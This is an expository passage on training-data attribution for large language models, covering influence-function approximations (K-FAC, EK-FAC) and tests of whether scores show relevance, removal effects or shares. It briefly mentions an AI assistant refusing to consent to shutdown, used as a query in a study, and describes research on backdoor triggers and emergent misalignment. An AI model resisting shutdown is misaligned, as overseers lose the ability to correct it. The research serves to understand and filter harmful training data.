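A large language model breaks most of the conditions discussed so far, and retraining it to check a score is rarely affordable. Researchers compute attribution scores for such models anyway, and readers may take a high score to support any of three claims about a training text:

- *Relevance:* the text has something to do with the behaviour, for instance because it states the fact that the model recalled.
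- *Removal:* training without the text would change the behaviour.
- *Share:* the text accounts for a stated part of the behaviour, such as 2 per cent.

A person can check whether a training text is relevant to a model's behaviour by reading it, but checking what removing the text would change requires retraining the model. Assigning the text a share of the behaviour also requires a rule for dividing the behaviour among the texts so that the shares add up to the whole. A text can be relevant even if claims about its removal or its share are false. For example, if a thousand texts state the same fact, each is relevant, but removing one probably changes nothing.

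### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers therefore approximate it, starting from the Gauss–Newton matrix G. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Its G is the average of vvᵀ, where v is the gradient of the log probability of tokens drawn from the model's own predictions.

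K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies G by first setting to zero the entries that pair weights from different layers, which leaves one block for each weight matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is a product asᵀ, where a is the layer's input and s is the gradient with respect to its output. Each entry of the block is therefore an average of the form E[a_i a_j s_k s_l]. K-FAC replaces this with E[a_i a_j] × E[s_k s_l], as if a and s were independent. The block then becomes the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ], and can be inverted by inverting those two. In the language model GPT-2, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights. Its block of G has 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have 10 million.

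EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the curvature (the eigenvalue) in each one by measuring the average squared gradient along it. Suppose that in one direction a² is 0 or 4 and s² is 0 or 2, each half of the time. K-FAC multiplies their averages, 2 and 1, and gets 2. EK-FAC uses the average of a²s², which is 4 if the large values always occur together.

Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic introduced EK-FAC to attribution in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They set each layer's damping constant to 0.1 times its average curvature, so a direction with a hundredth of the average curvature keeps only 9 per cent of its undamped movement. A few directions typically have most of the curvature, so most of the others are heavily damped.

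Attribution also requires the gradients of the training texts, and computing them for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Grosse and colleagues shared each pass through the data among dozens of queries, compressing each query's gradient to a rank-32 matrix. Other methods compress the training gradients and store them for reuse. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) first project each layer's gradient to a smaller matrix and then store only a low-rank approximation of it. With their most detailed projection for the GPT-2 layer above, a rank-one approximation takes 960 numbers instead of 147,456. In one test, scoring 233,000 training examples against 1,000 queries took 7 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for an earlier method that spent 96 per cent of its time loading gradients. They applied the method to a model with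 70 billion weights.

The choice of compression can change the scores considerably. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues compared compressed query gradients with projected training gradients, using the same model and the same kind of curvature approximation. The two sets of scores had rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.75. Adding the eigenvalue correction to K-FAC made much less difference, with correlations of at least 0.97. The comparison used only 16 pairs of test sentences for each grammatical phenomenon.

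### Models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They set out to estimate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a small adjustment to the trained network, and did not claim to predict the results of retraining. They did not test how well this function captures the effects of training, and they expected it to miss large changes, such as a reorganisation of the model's internal representations.

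They checked the scores against this quantity in small networks and in the 810-million-parameter model, but not in the larger models. EK-FAC correlated with it better than a plain inner product of gradients did, and about as well as a much slower iterative method. The scores covered only part of each network, leaving out the attention weights.

The best-known results concern how relevant the highest-scoring training texts are to a query. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the highest-scoring texts shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top text was a science-fiction passage in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks its departing crew why they can't stay. A larger, fine-tuned model produced the conversation, so the scores don't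 explain why the assistant gave its answer.

Grosse and colleagues also generally left out of their displayed examples any texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether such texts reflected an error in the method or a real influence. The examples therefore don't show how often a high-scoring text is relevant.

A score of 1 means adding one more copy of a text would multiply the probability of the model's whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a score above 1. They concluded that the answers drew on many training texts rather than a handful. If so, removing any one text would usually make little difference to an answer.

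### Finding examples of the same kind

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested relevance, meaning whether influence functions trace a model's answer to training examples of the same kind. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, which have about seven billion weights each and are small enough to fine-tune repeatedly. They trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. As a baseline, they ranked the training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of each one was to its representation of the query.

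For Llama 2, the table shows the percentage of cases in which each method picked out an example of the right kind. LiSSA is the iterative method that Koh and Liang used, and DataInf is a faster approximation for LoRA.

| Task | Inner product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8 per cent of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
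| Emotion in a sentence | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Type of sentence transformation | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor trigger, one in use | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor trigger, five in use | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When 8 per cent of the examples were harmful, a random choice would have been right 8 per cent of the time, but LiSSA was right only 0.3 per cent of the time. A few harmless examples with very large gradients probably topped the ranking for almost every query. Later studies rescale every gradient to the same length to prevent this, so part of the failure may be avoidable.

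Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results. One is that the Hessian has low rank, which makes the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ nearly equal to I/λ. That is true in flat directions, but the training gradients have no component in the flat directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix. In a direction with curvature 1, if the damping constant λ is 0.1, the damped inverse is 0.91 and I/λ is 10. Low rank alone therefore can't explain why LiSSA and the inner product gave almost identical results. Another possibility is that LiSSA stopped too early, which acts as extra damping.

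Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The influence scores were unstable during training, while representation similarity kept working. This fits the earlier evidence on unfinished training.

The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in the weights need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and on harmful ones both moved Llama 2's weights by a distance of about 0.13, but the model obeyed 0.5 per cent of harmful requests after the first and 91 per cent after the second. However, the attribution score also depends on the direction of the movement, so two movements of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The experiment therefore shows that distance is a poor measure of influence, but it does not show that the attribution score is a poor measure.

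None of these tests removed an example and retrained the model. They relied on the assumption that examples of the same kind are the most influential, which is reasonable for a backdoor trigger but less certain for an emotion. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and those chosen by representation similarity produced better models on the emotion and sentence tasks. This result is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't measure what the examples contributed to the original model.

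### Splitting a corpus by grammar and fact

Sindlinger and colleagues first established where a model had learned something, and only then tested the scores.

1. Divide the corpus into sentences that have a certain property and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that have the property. Keep the test items that only the first model gets right.
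3. Compute scores for those items and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences have the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar test item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. They ranked the training sentences by the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two have in common. The table gives the results for the largest model. Its last column shows the share of top-ten sentences that had the property, using the highest result from the three attribution methods.

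| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, whole corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Share in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Negative polarity | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
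| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |

The baseline was BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It was right every time on reflexives, since it only needs to find the word "himself". It matched the best attribution method on question word order and did worse on the other two phenomena. Of the attribution methods, K-FAC did best on all four phenomena, and TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients, did best on facts. Plain cosine similarity between gradients was the weakest.

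Most of the remaining top-ranked sentences were related to the grammar being tested. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Counting these partial matches makes the scores look better, but Sindlinger and colleagues defined them after inspecting what the method had found. They didn't retrain a model without the partial matches to test whether those sentences had helped.

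The results for facts were weaker. A fact here links two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and a sentence had the relevant property if it mentioned both. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences had it in the main corpus, and 26 per cent in a model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the entities. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their rescaling of the gradients, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence. BM25 did worse than the attribution methods, mostly because subtracting the score for the wrong answer removes one of the two entities from the search. It improved substantially without the subtraction.

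These results also show that a sentence's relevance to a fact differs from the effect of removing it. The reported accuracies imply that the Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. A new model was trained without the sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, which gave the plainest support for it. This model failed on 261 of the learned facts and still got about 60 per cent right. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other names for an entity, but a model can also infer a fact from indirect evidence. If an attribution method ranked the removed sentences highest for one of the facts the new model got right, it would score well on relevance but badly on removal.

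The study also used only one random seed and small models, and it scored only a sample of five million sentences. Outside such an experiment, a user rarely has an incorrect sentence to subtract, and for reflexives and negative polarity, ranking by the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to find the property.

### A different target and no Hessian

Two studies from 2026 changed the formula and then checked the scores by retraining. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues changed the target. Instead of the loss on one answer, they used

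m(θ) = vᵀa(x; θ),

where a(x; θ) is the activation of a chosen layer on input x and v is a direction that represents a trait, such as "evil". They kept the EK-FAC inverse Hessian. The purpose was to stop the scores from depending on incidental wording. For one violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the ordinary scores pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief. The new scores pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

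They fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Concept Influence reduced the unwanted trait more reliably than the ordinary formula on every dataset, with almost the same amount of computation. On a real collection of assistant conversations, however, a method that uses no gradients did best. It ranked each example by the product of its activation and v, and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 1,170 seconds. Training on the safest 5 per cent by this ranking gave the same score for following instructions as training on everything, but lowered the "evil" score from 2.3 to 0.8. This filter sometimes failed when the harmful training data looked very different from the test questions, as with mistakes in mathematics.

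In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice in one area makes a model give harmful answers in others. They computed scores with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity between gradients, which leaves out the inverse Hessian. EK-FAC was only slightly better. Cosine similarity was much faster, so they could repeat the experiment on ten other models.

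The main test used about 5,900 examples of bad career advice and a model with seven billion weights. The researchers removed a fifth of the examples, retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order, and measured how often its answers were misaligned.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| The highest-scoring fifth | about 40% |
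| The lowest-scoring fifth | almost 55% |

This is good evidence for the removal claim about groups. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, misalignment generally rose with the tenth's average score.

A safety classifier scored 0.9998 at separating good advice from bad in a mixture of the two, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, and EK-FAC scored 0.917. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by the classifier, so the classifier's advantage in identifying harmful examples did not make it better at finding the ones whose removal affected misalignment.

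Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between models trained from scratch, but here every run began from the same pretrained weights. Correlations between different models were often lower and sometimes negative, and filtering worked best with scores from the model being trained.

### Other checks by removal

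Most retraining checks on language models still use fine-tuning. In a typical design, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) removes between 50 and 300 of the highest-scoring blocks of text and fine-tunes GPT-2 again from its pretrained weights. This can test what the fine-tuning data contributed, but not what the model learned in pretraining.

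Sindlinger and colleagues describe a small pretraining test in which William Dai and colleagues used influence scores to look for indirect evidence of 15 grammatical phenomena in corpora of at most about 100 million words or tokens. Removing the highest-scoring sentences that a grammatical filter had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. So some high-scoring sentences that are only indirectly related to a grammatical phenomenon probably affect what a model learns.

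Redundant texts make removal harder to predict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that varies one feature of a corpus at a time, and both redundant texts and distracting ones lowered attribution performance. Adding up individual scores ignores redundancy completely. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples in a deleted group. If u is the sum of H⁻¹g_i over the group and M is the Hessian of the target, their estimate is

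(1/n) ∇mᵀu + (1/2n²) uᵀMu.

The added term matters most when the examples move the weights in similar directions. In logistic regression and small neural networks, the estimate with this term came much closer to the result of retraining without the group than the plain sum did. But the term corrects only for the curvature of the target. A prediction in linear regression has no curvature, so the term is zero and the estimate still misses the overlap between ten copies of one example.

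Heo and colleagues also used their method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Their method gave the best results on five of seven tasks, while choosing by ordinary influence did worse than choosing at random. They didn't test how well the method predicts the effect of removing training data at that scale.

### Shares of a behaviour

The evidence that influence scores measure each text's share of a behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that they predict the effect of removing texts. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence on the queries they examined. They call this measure "very crude" because it leaves out all negative scores. If three texts have scores of 6, 4 and −9, the first has 60 per cent of the positive influence,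 but its score is six times the net total of 1. Neither number measures how much of the behaviour the text produced. Cosine similarities are even less suitable, because rescaling the gradients discards the predicted size of each effect.

The retraining results show that even perfect predictions of the effect of removing examples would leave their shares of the misalignment undefined. In the experiment on career advice, removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the misalignment rate, which suggests that a fifth of the data accounts for almost none of the misalignment. But training on a random twentieth alone produced at least as much misalignment as training on everything, which suggests that a twentieth accounts for all of it. Both measurements are correct, but they imply different shares because the examples are largely interchangeable and their effects don't add up.

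The Shapley value can define each training example's share of the total effect. It averages the effect of adding that example to each subset of the others, and the shares add up to the total. Computing it exactly would take far more retraining than any removal check. An attribution score computed at the final weights measures only the effect of a small change to the full dataset, not an average over subsets.

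The reliability of influence scores matters for proposals to pay the owners of training data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) compares each data source's average influence score with a direct measure of its usefulness to a small model. In preliminary experiments, the two had a negative rank correlation in several subject areas, so payments based on influence scores would have tended to favour the less useful sources in those areas.
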